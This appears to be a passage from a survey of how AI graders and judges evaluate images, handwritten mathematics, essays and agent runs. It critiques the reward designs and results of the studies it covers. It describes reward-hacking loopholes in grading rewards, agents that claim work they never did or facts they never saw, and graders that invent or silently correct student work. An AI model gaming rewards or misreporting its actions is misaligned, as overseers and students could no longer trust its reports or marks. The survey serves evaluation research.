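Park and colleagues used the same kind of alteration to find out why graders go wrong. They tested graders on pairs consisting of a correct response and one whose only error was visual. They also asked each grader the original question about the picture. If a grader misjudged the pair and also got the question wrong, they counted the mistake as misperception. If it misjudged the pair but answered the question correctly, they concluded that it had seen the detail but followed the incorrect response anyway.

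| Grader | Pair judged correctly | Misjudged, question answered wrongly | Misjudged, question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after this training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Before training, more than half of each grader's mistakes were of the second kind, like the one about the park bench. This split is approximate because a grader can answer a question correctly by luck. Training reduced both kinds of mistake.

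The altered responses contributed less to general grading ability. In an ablation with 10,000 training examples per version, Park and colleagues measured how well the grader's scores correlated with human scores on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The correlation was 0.404 before training, 0.454 after training on ordinary preference pairs, 0.458 with pairs made from the altered responses and 0.476 with the ranking reward. Ordinary pairs therefore account for most of the gain. The ablation doesn't cover the visual-error test, where one would expect the altered responses to matter most.

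The paper's claim that its graders score about as well as GPT-4o also needs correcting. The paper reports average correlations of 0.466 and 0.457 for its two trained graders and 0.439 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure is the plain average of its results on fourteen tasks. The trained graders' results on the same tasks average 0.350 and 0.381, so their overall figures must have been calculated in some other way.

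### Drawing a box around the error

A correct ranking doesn't show which detail the grader noticed. *OmniVerifier-M1* asks for the location as well. Its grader receives a prompt and a picture, decides whether the picture satisfies the prompt and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the error. Where the proof graders needed a meta-verifier to check a reported error, here a formula compares the box with a reference box:

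overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If the grader draws a box of the right size but shifts it sideways by half its width, the score is 1/3.

The researchers compared this with written explanations, which a small language model checked against a reference explanation. They trained two graders with each method and tested them on ViVerBench, a benchmark for checking pictures.

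| Grader | Before this training | Trained with boxes | Trained with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.670 |

Boxes and explanations are level on accuracy, although the paper says boxes are better. Scoring a box takes 0.021 milliseconds, compared with 20.2 for an explanation, and each training step with boxes took about a fifth less time. The table compares trained graders with their starting points, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from locating errors and how much from further training on verdicts.

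The paper also claims that boxes prevent reward hacking. They remove the model that a grader could learn to persuade, but other loopholes remain. If the error fills 40% of the picture, a grader can score 0.4 by drawing a box around the whole picture, without searching for the error. A well-placed box also doesn't show whether the grader identified the error correctly. A grader that boxes a dog because it should be brown gets the same score as one that correctly boxes it because there should be no dog.

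### Separating the verdict from the location

*OmniVerifier-M1* tried two ways of combining the verdict with the box. The first, joint training, uses

R = R_format + V × L,

where V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the picture is sound, and the overlap score if it is faulty. A grader that rightly rejects a picture but draws its box in the wrong place earns nothing beyond the format reward, the same as a grader that passes the picture.

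This encourages a grader that locates errors badly to pass doubtful pictures, much as the reward of Kong and colleagues discourages rejecting a proof without finding its flaw. If the grader's expected overlap is v, rejecting a picture earns a higher expected reward than passing it only when the probability that the picture is faulty exceeds 1/(1 + v). This threshold is about 67% for an overlap of 0.5 and 80% for 0.25.

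According to the paper, joint training has a related problem. The grader gets feedback on its box only when its verdict is correct, so if it recognises 65% of the faulty pictures, it learns nothing about location from the other 35%. The alternative, decoupled training, uses two copies of each faulty picture and rewards the grader only for its verdict on one and only for its box on the other.

Decoupled training raised OmniVerifier-7B's overall ViVerBench score from 0.661 to 0.668 and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.671 to 0.680. On RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can find a described object, their scores rose from 0.780 to 0.791 and from 0.847 to 0.866, respectively. The gains were largest on tasks that involve finding things. For example, OmniVerifier-7B's score for checking counts rose from 0.640 to 0.710. But scores on mazes fell from 0.497 to 0.441 for OmniVerifier-7B and from 0.458 to 0.380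 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Changing the picture instead of the answer

None of these rewards directly tests whether a verdict depends on the picture. One way to test this is to keep the text the same and change the picture so that the correct verdict changes. Suppose an answer says the tallest bar in a chart is blue when it is red. The grader should fail the answer, then pass it once the bar is recoloured blue. A grader that still fails it seems not to have looked at the picture.

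Khanbayov and Kurban turn this test into a Verdict Grounding Score:

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-saving the picture

Re-saving the picture leaves its content intact, so the second term removes changes caused by an unstable grader. A grader gets 0 if it ignores pictures and 1 if it always follows them.

They object that a low score may mean the grader ignored the picture, or that it looked but failed to register the edit. The verdict stays the same in both cases, so the VGS can't distinguish them. They call this the perceptibility confound.

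To separate the explanations, they add a detection test on the *unedited* picture. The grader scores a correct answer and a copy with one false visual claim, and the detection rate is how often the correct answer scores higher. If the wording offers no clue, a grader that ignores the picture will score the correct answer higher at most half the time. A rate reliably above one half therefore means the grader is using the picture, even if its VGS is low.

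Together, the two tests also estimate how many edits the grader misses. Let a be the share of original pictures in which the grader reads the relevant detail correctly, and b the same share for edited pictures.

1. In the detection test, the grader prefers the correct answer only when it reads the original detail correctly, so the detection rate equals a.
2. After the edit, its verdict on the false claim changes only when it reads the new detail correctly, so the share of changed verdicts equals b.
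3. Subtracting gives a − b = detection rate − VGS − share changed by re-saving.

The calculation assumes that the verdict depends on a single detail, that the grader scores both answers by the same standard, and that it never misreads the original as showing the false value. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, LLaVA-OneVision had a detection rate of 0.65 and a VGS of 0.21, and re-saving changed 3% of its verdicts. By this estimate, the model read 65% of the original charts correctly but only 24% of the edited ones.

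### How many low scores were false alarms

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine graders on four question sets, which gives 36 combinations. In 11 of these, the VGS was below 0.20, low enough that a developer might conclude the grader ignores pictures. In six of the 11, the detection rate was above one half, and the researchers classify these as false alarms. The false alarms involve four of the graders.

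| Grader | Question set (number of items) | VGS | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ScienceQA (22) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HallusionBench (104) | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3 | HallusionBench (104) | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3 | MathVista (16) | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | HallusionBench (104) | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ChartQA (100) | −0.05 | 0.51 |

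Only the first two of the six rows that Khanbayov and Kurban call "certified" are convincing. The other four detection rates are close enough to one half that chance could explain them. When they ran five of the graders without pictures, the highest detection rate was 0.64, and only the first two rows exceed that. The lower rates could still be meaningful, because a grader that often gives both answers the same score would have a detection rate below one half by chance. A false alarm on one question set also doesn't clear a grader on others. On ChartQA, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a VGS of 0.04 and a detection rate of 0.21.

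The detection test can also go wrong if the text gives the answer away. The ScienceQA items show a map with one American state highlighted and ask for its capital. In the first version, the answers named the state, so graders without the picture could spot a wrong capital from memory, and they detected nearly every error. Removing the state's name from the answers and the question wasn't enough, because the false capital was usually missing from the multiple-choice options, so graders could still spot it without the picture. Fixing this as well reduced the set from 48 items to 22.

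The most striking false alarm was for Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA. The average score it gave fell from 8.2 to 6.5 when the researchers edited the map, so it had detected the change. The VGS missed this because it counts only changes between pass and fail, and the model's scores rarely crossed the pass mark. The detection test compares the scores themselves, so it picked up the change.

There is also little direct evidence that graders miss edits because they can't see them. If they did, they should notice larger edits more often. Khanbayov and Kurban changed bars in charts by different amounts for four graders, and three responded no more often to larger changes. The fourth showed a statistically significant trend, but its response rate barely varied with the size of the change. They define a "reading" as the value that the verdict uses, so a grader that sees a bar turn blue but follows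 the text instead has the same reading as one that never saw the change. Their tests can therefore show that a grader uses pictures, but not whether it missed or disregarded a particular edit.

### Penalising only what the grader could see

This distinction matters for a faithfulness penalty because a developer could easily deduct reward whenever an edit leaves the verdict unchanged. Suppose two graders each judge 100 edited pictures. The first can read the changed detail in only 45 of them, but always bases its verdict on the detail when it can read it. The second can read the detail in 80, but follows the text instead in half of those. Neither changes its verdict when it can't read the detail.

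| | Poor eyesight, follows the picture | Good eyesight, often follows the text |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change as they should | 45 | 40 |
| Penalties if every unchanged verdict counts | 55 | 60 |
| Penalties if only details the grader can read count | 0 | 40 |

The simple penalty treats the two graders almost alike, although the first never ignored anything it saw. Training with this penalty could teach the first grader to change its verdicts by guessing, since it has no other way to avoid the deductions. With the second penalty, the developer also asks the grader directly about the detail in the edited picture, and deducts reward only if the grader answers correctly but leaves its verdict unchanged.

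A grader that can't make out details in an image is still unreliable, and the outcome reward will already be lower when its verdicts are wrong. But this problem needs a different remedy, such as sharper images or training in locating details. The direct question would also need its own reward, because otherwise a grader could avoid the penalty by answering as if it could not see the detail.

None of the three training methods makes this distinction in its reward. Under the ranking reward of Park and colleagues, a grader that miscounts the apples loses as much reward as one that counts them correctly and then accepts the response anyway. But their error analysis separates these two cases by asking the grader directly, and the same question could be used to decide when to apply a penalty.

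## Graders of student work that read what should have been written

An automated grader may correct a student's mistakes while reading handwritten homework. Suppose a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, then hands in a photograph of the work. The model that transcribes it can simplify fractions correctly, and it returns a line in which the pupil divides both numbers by 16. A second model marks this text, cites the division and gives full marks. A meta-verifier that compares the rationale with the transcription will find nothing wrong, because the transcription already contains the correction.

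### From photograph to mark

A vision model converts a photograph into numerical codes, then writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the codes, its instructions and what it has already written. When the ink is faint, the codes do little to narrow down what the student wrote, so the model relies on what usually comes next. In mathematics, that is probably a correct line, because any particular mistake is rare in its training text.

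Some developers have one model transcribe the page, writing equations in a typesetting notation and describing diagrams in words, and another mark the transcription. Others give a single model a photograph of the page, the rubric and often a reference solution, and have it read and mark in one step, so it has the right answer in its prompt while it is reading.

### Misreadings in a circuits course

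Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the two-step arrangement in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*. They collected 1,334 handwritten solutions to 62 circuit problems from 29 undergraduates. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted transcriptions of 513 of the solutions, and experts corrected them against the photographs. The corrected transcriptions are meant to be nearly word for word, including the students' mistakes.

In one of these solutions, a student correctly differentiated c₁e^(−t) + c₂e^(−3t) and got −c₁e^(−t) − 3c₂e^(−3t). Gemini's draft dropped the first minus sign, which made the student's calculus look wrong. The draft also described a parallel circuit as a series one.

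The researchers tested six models as readers and gave all of them the problem statement to help with unclear handwriting. Only the two Qwen models were also explicitly instructed not to solve the problem, correct the mathematics or fill in missing steps. If the student wrote "F = m", the reader had to return "F = m" and not "F = ma". The other four were instructed to transcribe accurately, but their instructions didn't include these prohibitions. No model was tested with both sets of instructions, so the study doesn't show whether the prohibitions helped.

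Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each transcription with the experts' version to find misreadings. In a check on 186 transcriptions, it found 296 of the 326 misreadings that a human expert had marked and raised 26 false alarms. The comparison may slightly favour Gemini's own readings, because any error the experts missed in its draft became part of the reference.

GPT-5.1 then marked every version against a rubric that deducted marks for errors in equations, method, units and calculation, and for incomplete work. The last two columns of the table show how often it agreed with the experts on whether a solution contained any mistake, and how often it made exactly the same deductions.

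| Source of the text | Solutions with a misreading | Agreement on any mistake | Same deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified transcription | – | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.6% | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 85.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.7% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.4% | 75.1% | 56.9% |

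Even with the verified transcriptions, GPT-5.1 scored well below a graduate teaching assistant, who made the same deductions as the experts on 81.3% of solutions. The dataset lists the students' accuracy as 72.1%. If that means the experts deducted nothing from 72.1% of solutions, a grader that gave everyone full marks would match the experts that often. GPT-5.1 did better than that only with the verified transcriptions or Gemini 3's reading.

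### Separating reading from judgement

The first row of the table is an oracle baseline, in which the grader receives verified text. The same grader marks the same work in every row, so the gap between the first row and any other is the net effect of having to read the handwriting. GPT-5.1's deductions differed from the experts' on 38.0% of solutions when it read the handwriting and on 25.5% when it was given the verified text. Misreading therefore accounts for 12.5 points, or about a third of the disagreement, and the rest comes from how GPT-5.1 and the experts applied the rubric. For judging only whether a solution contains any mistake, misreading accounts for just over half of the disagreement.

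For Gemini 3, the gap in exact deductions is one solution out of 513. Yet by the researchers' count, 7.6% of its misreadings, about two dozen, led to a wrong mark. Some of these were presumably in solutions that GPT-5.1 would have marked wrongly anyway, and others may have cancelled out.

In a hypothetical example, a grader marks 100 scripts twice, once from the photograph and once from a verified transcription. A grading counts as right if it matches the teacher's mark.

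| | Right from the photograph | Wrong from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from the verified text** | 75 | 13 |
| **Wrong from the verified text** | 3 | 9 |

The grader marks 88 scripts correctly from the verified text and 78 from the photograph. The net loss of 10 comes from 13 scripts that it marks wrongly only from the photograph, minus 3 that it marks correctly only from the photograph. In those 3, the grader might be too harsh on an untidy but valid method, which the reader happens to tidy into the textbook version. The 9 scripts that it marks wrongly both times point to poor judgement.

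Some of the 13 and the 3 could also be due to chance, because a grader may mark identical text differently from one run to the next. Marking the verified text twice would show how often that happens, but Sun and colleagues ran each combination once.

The 13 spoiled scripts could also include two different problems. Suppose that in 9 of them a misread digit made sound working look wrong, and in the other 4 the reader silently corrected faulty working. To detect a habit of correcting, a developer could look at the lines where pupils had made mistakes. If the reader miscopied 12 of those lines and 10 of the copies were mathematically correct, careless reading would be an unlikely explanation, since a random slip rarely produces the right answer.

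Sun and colleagues have the data to count how often the grader silently corrected a student's work, but they sort misreadings by what was misread (symbols, notation, diagrams, or text and logic), so corrections aren't counted separately. They report that misreadings mainly caused wrongful deductions, so students in this course probably lost more marks from careless reading than they gained from silent correction.

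### Using the answer to find misreadings

The researchers then tried to correct the marks without a verified transcription. GPT-5.1 rechecked every solution that had lost marks, using a list of typical misreadings, and decided whether the student or the reader had made each apparent mistake. A teaching assistant marked the unclear cases, and GPT-5.1 marked the others again, ignoring suspected misreadings. On 821 new solutions, exact agreement with the experts rose from 66.9% to 75.8% when GPT-5.1 was the reader and from 69.9% to 74.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was. The teaching assistant handled under 5% of the solutions.

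This procedure may also credit students with working they didn't do. One of its rules treats a mistake in the middle of a derivation as a misreading if the final answer is correct. The pupil who struck out the sixes made this kind of mistake and would probably get the marks back. The procedure also re-examines only solutions that lost marks, so it misses any that got full marks because the reader had corrected the student's mistakes.

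The study measures misreading and adjusts marks afterwards, but neither the reader nor the grader pays a penalty for unsupported text.

### Reading and marking in one step

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) used the single-model arrangement because earlier work had found it more accurate. They gave their graders photographs of 600 answers to five questions from two university courses, numerical methods and dynamics. They prompted the graders to transcribe each answer and decide on every item in the instructor's rubric. Instructors had already marked the same items.

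The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the instructors on 89% to 99% of rubric items, depending on the question. For each disagreement, the researchers read the model's output and judged whether the model had misread the work or misapplied the rubric. They attribute 87% of Gemini's errors to transcription.

That figure is close to the plain average of the rates for the five questions, which gives a question with about five errors the same weight as one with about 130. If every error counts equally, the published percentages imply about 75%. Transcription is still the main cause, but about a quarter of the errors would come from applying the rubric.

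The researchers had no verified transcriptions, so these attributions rest on their own reading of each case. A grader might both misread a line and misapply the rubric, and then correcting the transcription wouldn't correct the mark. The share is much higher than the third found for GPT-5.1 in the circuits course, but the circuits comparison required identical deductions, which leaves more room for disagreement about the rubric.

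In some of the errors, the models silently corrected the student's work or invented parts of it. When photographs were blurred or rotated, the models sometimes supplied text that wasn't on the page but resembled the reference solution, which raised the score. In one case, the grader noted that the photograph was rotated by 90 degrees, transcribed a complete vector calculation, and declared it all correct and equivalent to the instructor's answer.

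Gemini 3 Flash wrongly credited a rubric item about 2.5 times as often as it failed to credit one the student had earned, the reverse of the pattern in the circuits course. Seeing the reference solution may have encouraged this, as the marking scheme seems to have led Kimi to credit a student with a proof described only in the scheme. But the two GPT models had the same prompt and made both kinds of error about equally often. Running each grader on the same photographs with and without the reference solution would test this explanation.

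Levine and colleagues also note that human graders could often mark a partly legible page by guessing what the student meant. The instructors' marks may therefore credit some working that nobody can read, and a model that declined to guess would count as wrong. Like the circuits study, this one measures unfaithful grading without penalising it. The remedies the researchers suggest are mostly practical, such as better cameras and showing students the transcription before they submit.

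### A reward for finding the student's error

Of the studies of handwriting here, only one puts a price on an invented error. In October 2025, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *VEHME*, presented a grader with 7 billion parameters that reads a photographed solution, decides whether it is correct and describes where any error is. They first trained it to imitate gradings that another model, QwQ-32B, had written from typed versions of student work. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

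R = R_match + R_loc + R_len + R_cos + R_rep.

R_match is 1 if the verdict agrees with the label, and R_loc is 1 if the grader describes the error correctly. R_len adds 0.25 for a response of at least 150 tokens, R_cos adjusts the reward for length in a different way, and R_rep discourages repetition.

Only R_loc depends on what the student wrote in a particular place. R_match depends only on whether the verdict is right, and the other terms concern the form of the response. The table leaves out R_cos and R_rep and assumes a response of at least 150 tokens.

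| Grading of a solution that contains an error | R_match | R_loc | R_len | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails it and finds the error | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Fails it for an invented error | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Passes it | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A grader that invents an error thus loses 1 point but keeps more than half the reward. Under the multiplicative reward of Shao and colleagues, it would lose the whole reward. No term checks the rest of the rationale, so a grader that passes a sound solution can describe steps the student never wrote and lose nothing.

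QwQ-32B also decides whether the description of an error is correct. It works only with text, so it can't check the photograph and might accept a grader's plausible misreading of a line. The same model wrote the training examples and scored the locations both during training and in the final test. Part of the measured improvement may therefore be the grader's growing agreement with QwQ-32B.

On AIHub, a Korean collection of school mathematics that the researchers had balanced between right and wrong answers, the base model gave the correct verdict 46.7% of the time and VEHME 73.0%. Accuracy in locating errors rose from 38.0% to 61.1%. Without reinforcement learning, verdict accuracy was only 46.9%, so the improvement in verdicts depended on that stage. The researchers removed all the reward terms together, so the comparison doesn't show what R_loc contributed.

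VEHME did much worse on FERMAT, a set of handwritten solutions, about 85% of which contain deliberate errors. Its verdicts were correct 62.6% of the time, while a grader that failed every solution would have been right about 85% of the time. It located errors correctly 31.9% of the time.

It is also unclear how closely VEHME reads the handwriting. For AIHub, the researchers shrank the photographs to about 224 by 224 pixels, which would blur much of the handwriting on a full page. Using four times as many pixels raised verdict accuracy by only 2.7 points. The answers may have been short enough to stay legible, or the grader may have relied on other clues. A blind baseline would help show which.

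One part of Nguyen and colleagues' design addresses reading directly. A separate program draws boxes around the lines of handwriting before the image goes to the grader. On the 100 answers with the most steeply tilted writing, the grader's verdicts were correct 75% of the time with the boxes and 62% without them.

### Whether cited passages affect an essay's score

Essays are usually typed, so handwriting is rarely a problem, but a grader can still choose its evidence after settling on a score. Talsania and colleagues (ACL 2026 student workshop) looked for signs of this in human tutors, who gave marks on ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence for each.

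The number of passages tutors cited had little to do with the marks they gave. One tutor cited four passages on characters in one essay and gave a third of the available marks, but cited a single passage on theme in another and gave full marks. Across the data, the numbers of passages cited under the ten criteria explained only 16% of the variation in total scores. A single striking paragraph can reasonably earn full marks and four weak ones can justify a low score, so this doesn't show that tutors chose passages after deciding the marks.

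The paper's main test uses the reconstructed scores described in the first section. Its formula treats a criterion as supported if the tutor cites any passage for it, whatever the passage says. For one essay, the researchers conclude that cited evidence explicitly supports 36.6 of the 40 marks, but an irrelevant passage in the same place would have given the same figure.

No tutor re-marked an essay after a passage had been changed, so the study can't establish whether the cited evidence influenced the original scores. It also doesn't penalise anyone for citing evidence that had no influence. A developer could easily test an automated grader directly by rewriting the cited passage to remove the quality the grader praised, leaving the rest of the essay alone, and having the grader score it again. If the grader cited a vivid description to justify a high mark but gave the same mark to a dull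 version, the description probably wasn't the reason for the mark.

### What a failed quotation does to a score

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RULERS*, make quotations a condition for a high score. Their method works with existing models and cuts scores after the fact, as the audits of agents in the next section also do. It first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. For each trait of an essay, such as its organisation, the grader marks the checklist items 0, 1 or 2, and the method converts the average into a score:

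s = 1 + (S − 1) × μ, rounded to a whole number,

where S is the highest possible score and μ is the average rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The grader must also supply m quotations for the trait, and a program checks whether each one matches the text. If fewer than m pass, the trait's score becomes

min(s, τ − 1).

Here τ is presumably the lowest score that counts as high, because the paper requires the quotations for high proficiency. A failed quotation therefore caps the score at τ − 1 rather than subtracting a fixed amount, so a score already that low doesn't change.

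As an invented example, suppose scores run from 1 to 6, τ is 5 and m is 2. A checklist average of 0.8 gives a score of 5, which stands if both quotations match the essay and drops to 4 if one or both don't. An average of 0.4 gives a score of 3, even if the grader made up both quotations. The cap limits unsupported high scores, but it doesn't penalise a grader for justifying a low score with invented quotations.

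The researchers say that this makes high scores impossible without verifiable evidence, which is true of the trait score at this stage, but later steps adjust the scores. A regression combines the trait scores with measures of how many citations failed, and the method then stretches or compresses the results to fit the distribution of human scores. A failed quotation can affect the final score again through the regression, and an essay with a capped trait could still get a higher final score than the cap suggests.

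The check also establishes only that the words appear in the essay. A grader that gives a high mark for organisation can pass it by copying any two sentences. Someone would have to read the sentences to decide whether they show good organisation, as a meta-verifier does with the errors reported in a proof.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare the full method with a version that had no quotations or checks. Without them, weighted kappa with human scores fell from 0.708 to 0.683 on ASAP 2.0 (argumentative essays) and from 0.529 to 0.509 on DREsS (writing by learners of English). Both drops are within the uncertainty of the estimates. On ASAP 2.0, the version without quotations still did far better than an ordinary grading prompt with the same adjustment to the human scale, which reached 0.541, so most of the improvement there must come from the rest of the method, such as the checklist.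 The researchers removed the quotations and the cap together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cutting scores.

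## Graders of agents' work: cutting scores that no evidence supports

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or clicking through websites. A grader may see the report that the agent usually writes about what it did, a log of each action and what the tools returned (called the trace), and the files, databases or web pages that the work leaves behind. The report is the easiest to read, but it can include work that the agent never did.

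Some researchers lower a score after grading if the trace and files don't support it, and others make the grader collect and check its evidence before giving a verdict. Neither method guarantees that the verdict follows from the evidence. In two recent studies, judges had the evidence they needed but gave verdicts that contradicted it.

### An audit after the grading

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on up to 233 tasks each, for a total of 9,218 runs. Fixed rules alone scored more than half of the runs. For the other 4,096, a language model, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, set all or part of the score, which ranged from 0 to 1. This judge received the task, a rubric, the final files and a summary of the trace.

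In pilot tests, the judge sometimes gave credit for work the agent hadn't done. In one task, the agent had to look at a picture of a book and save a file naming the disease that killed its author. The agent wrote the right answer inside text that looked like a command to save a file, but it never ran a command and the file didn't exist. The judge gave it full marks. In another task, the agent reported that a table contained no anomalies, but the judge mistook the rubric's reference answer for the agent's and credited it with finding two.

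To catch such cases, Liu and colleagues added an audit:

1. A program checks every judged run with a score above zero for signs of thin evidence. It considers how much the agent wrote, whether it saved a file, whether it used a tool and how many tokens the run took. The paper lists these features but not the thresholds.
2. A second judge from another model family, Claude Opus 4.6, reviews each flagged run. It receives the full trace, the files, the rubric, and the first judge's score and reasons.
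3. If the second judge finds that the evidence doesn't support the score as a whole, the score becomes zero. Otherwise it stands.

As a formula,

audited score = (1 − h) × original score,

where h is 1 if the second judge finds the score unsupported and 0 otherwise. This is the multiplicative penalty from the first section, with a support score that can only be 0 or 1.

The program flagged 182 of the 4,096 runs, and the second judge cut the scores of 143 of them to zero, or 3.5% of all judged runs. In 86 of the 143, the agent had repeated the same steps until it filled its context, and the judge had still given it credit. Another 26 involved answers taken from the rubric, and 20 involved imitation commands like the one above. The remaining 11 were garbled outputs or runs that had timed out.

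Most of the unearned credit had gone to the weaker models. The 12 open-weight models that the researchers ran on a single graphics card accounted for 124 of the 143 cases. These cases made up about 4.6% of those models' runs, compared with 0.3% for the 30 models reached through commercial services. Without the audit, the comparison would have unfairly favoured the local models.

Human experts also scored a sample of 100 runs. The average difference between their scores and the judge's was 0.098 before the audit and 0.049 after it. An average difference doesn't show how often the experts would have agreed that a score should be zero. The improvement may also come from very few runs. The audit can only remove a score, so each correction reduces the total error by at most 1, and as few as five corrections could produce the total reduction of 4.9. The result also doesn't show that using a second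 model family helped, because the second judge also saw the full trace instead of a summary.

### Only generous scores come up for review

The audit covers only scores above zero and can only lower them, so it can correct overly generous scores but not overly harsh ones. It is also all-or-nothing. The table shows three invented cases, on the assumption that the program flags every run it is allowed to flag and the second judge makes no mistakes.

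| First judge's score | Score the work deserves | Score after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The audit corrects only the first case. In the second, the whole score stands because the evidence supports part of it. In the third, the first judge might have overlooked a file that the agent had saved correctly, but no second judge reviews a score of zero. An agent trained on these scores could therefore lose the reward for good work.

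### Checking each claim before the verdict

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) check the evidence before the grader gives its verdict. Their grader, Sauron, marks each criterion in a rubric as met or unmet. In their example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies only that the report is done. One criterion requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data.

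An investigating model searches the trace and the final files with small queries. It finds a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data. It then submits each finding as a claim, with a pointer to the source. A program checks exact values, while claims that need interpretation go to another model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron rejects any claim whose source it can't retrieve. The investigating model then proposes a verdict, which a final step accepts only if the verified claims support it. Here the totals differ, so the criterion is unmet.

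A criterion that is still undecided when the search budget runs out also counts as unmet. Missing evidence therefore counts against the agent, whereas in OmniStepBench a positive score stands unless the audit overturns it.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, for which people had labelled 2,586 criteria. They measured how well it found the unmet criteria, about 30% of the total. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, 94% of the criteria that Sauron marked unmet were unmet, and it found 97% of all the unmet ones. The harmonic mean of these figures, called F1, was 0.96. The strongest rival, Gandalf, which inspects the final files but not the trace, reached 0.92 at a higher cost. Sauron led on all eight underlying models, by 0.03 on average.

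The researchers also planted faults in other runs, such as fabricated claims and actions that silently failed, and paired each faulty run with a clean one. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Even with the full trace, Gandalf flagged 74% of the faulty runs and 7% of the clean ones.

Much of this accuracy comes from access to the trace. When Sauron had no access to it, its F1 fell by 0.15 on a smaller test set. When Sauron could read the trace but didn't check its claims, F1 fell by only 0.03 and the cost dropped by 40%. All the benefit of checking came from claims that needed interpretation.

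Scale AI, where most of the researchers work, built both test sets from its own data. On TRAIL, an outside benchmark of real agent errors, Sauron located 73% of the errors in the larger part of the set, compared with 55% for the better of two rivals, and cost about twice as much. But this measure counts only the errors found, so a grader that flags more places has an advantage.

Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In 48 of these cases, it applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did, for example by failing the agent over a single subclause. Checking the claims had left few factual errors, so in all but three of the 65 cases the disagreement was over how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed.

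### A right answer that the agent never checked

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to agents that browse the web. One agent, asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout, answered that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition. But the only page the agent had reached was a list of search results on topics such as diabetes burnout. The answer sounds plausible, so a grader that reads nothing else might accept it.

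For each of 220 tasks in English and Korean, people listed what an agent would have to see to justify its answer, such as a price or an item's dimensions. A judge then asks three yes-or-no questions, each worth 1 or 0. Does the answer complete the task (s)? Do the screenshots contain the required evidence (e)? Does that evidence support the main claims in the answer (g)? The three scores are

- task success = s
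- evidence success = s × e
- grounded success = s × e × g

A correct answer that the agent never verified counts towards the first score only. The table gives the results for the three commercial agents, with both languages combined.

| Agent | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 83.2% | 70.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude | 75.9% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| GPT | 60.9% | 49.5% | 35.0% |

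Claude completed more tasks than GPT, but GPT had more grounded successes. The separate scores also show where each agent goes wrong. Gemini lost 12.7 points because it hadn't seen the required evidence and another 21.8 because its answers claimed more than the evidence showed. If grounded success were the only reward in training, both kinds of answer would score zero, the same as a failed task.

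The first score is a weak test of correctness because it depends only on the request and the answer, so some of the unverified answers may also be wrong. However, Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their standard may be too strict with answers that combine evidence with reasonable common sense.

Their judge first writes down what each screenshot shows and then works from these notes. It agreed with human labels 89% to 97% of the time when it used the notes and 58% to 72% when it used the screenshots directly, depending on the length of the run. But the judge can't use details that the notes leave out. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the notes omitted the relevant details, so the judge couldn't verify the answer.

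### Seeing both sides and choosing one

The methods so far assume that a judge with good evidence will reach a verdict that fits it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested this on fact-checking judges. These judges don't grade agents, but all their evidence is in the prompt, so a failed search can't explain a bad verdict.

The judges could mark a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by people with lung disease. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three models read both parts of the evidence and returned "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

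On 150 claims labelled conflicting in AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, the panel chose one side 18.7% of the time. Four newer judges, each working alone, did so 21.3% to 48.0% of the time. The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail, included an instruction not to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three examples of the label's use.

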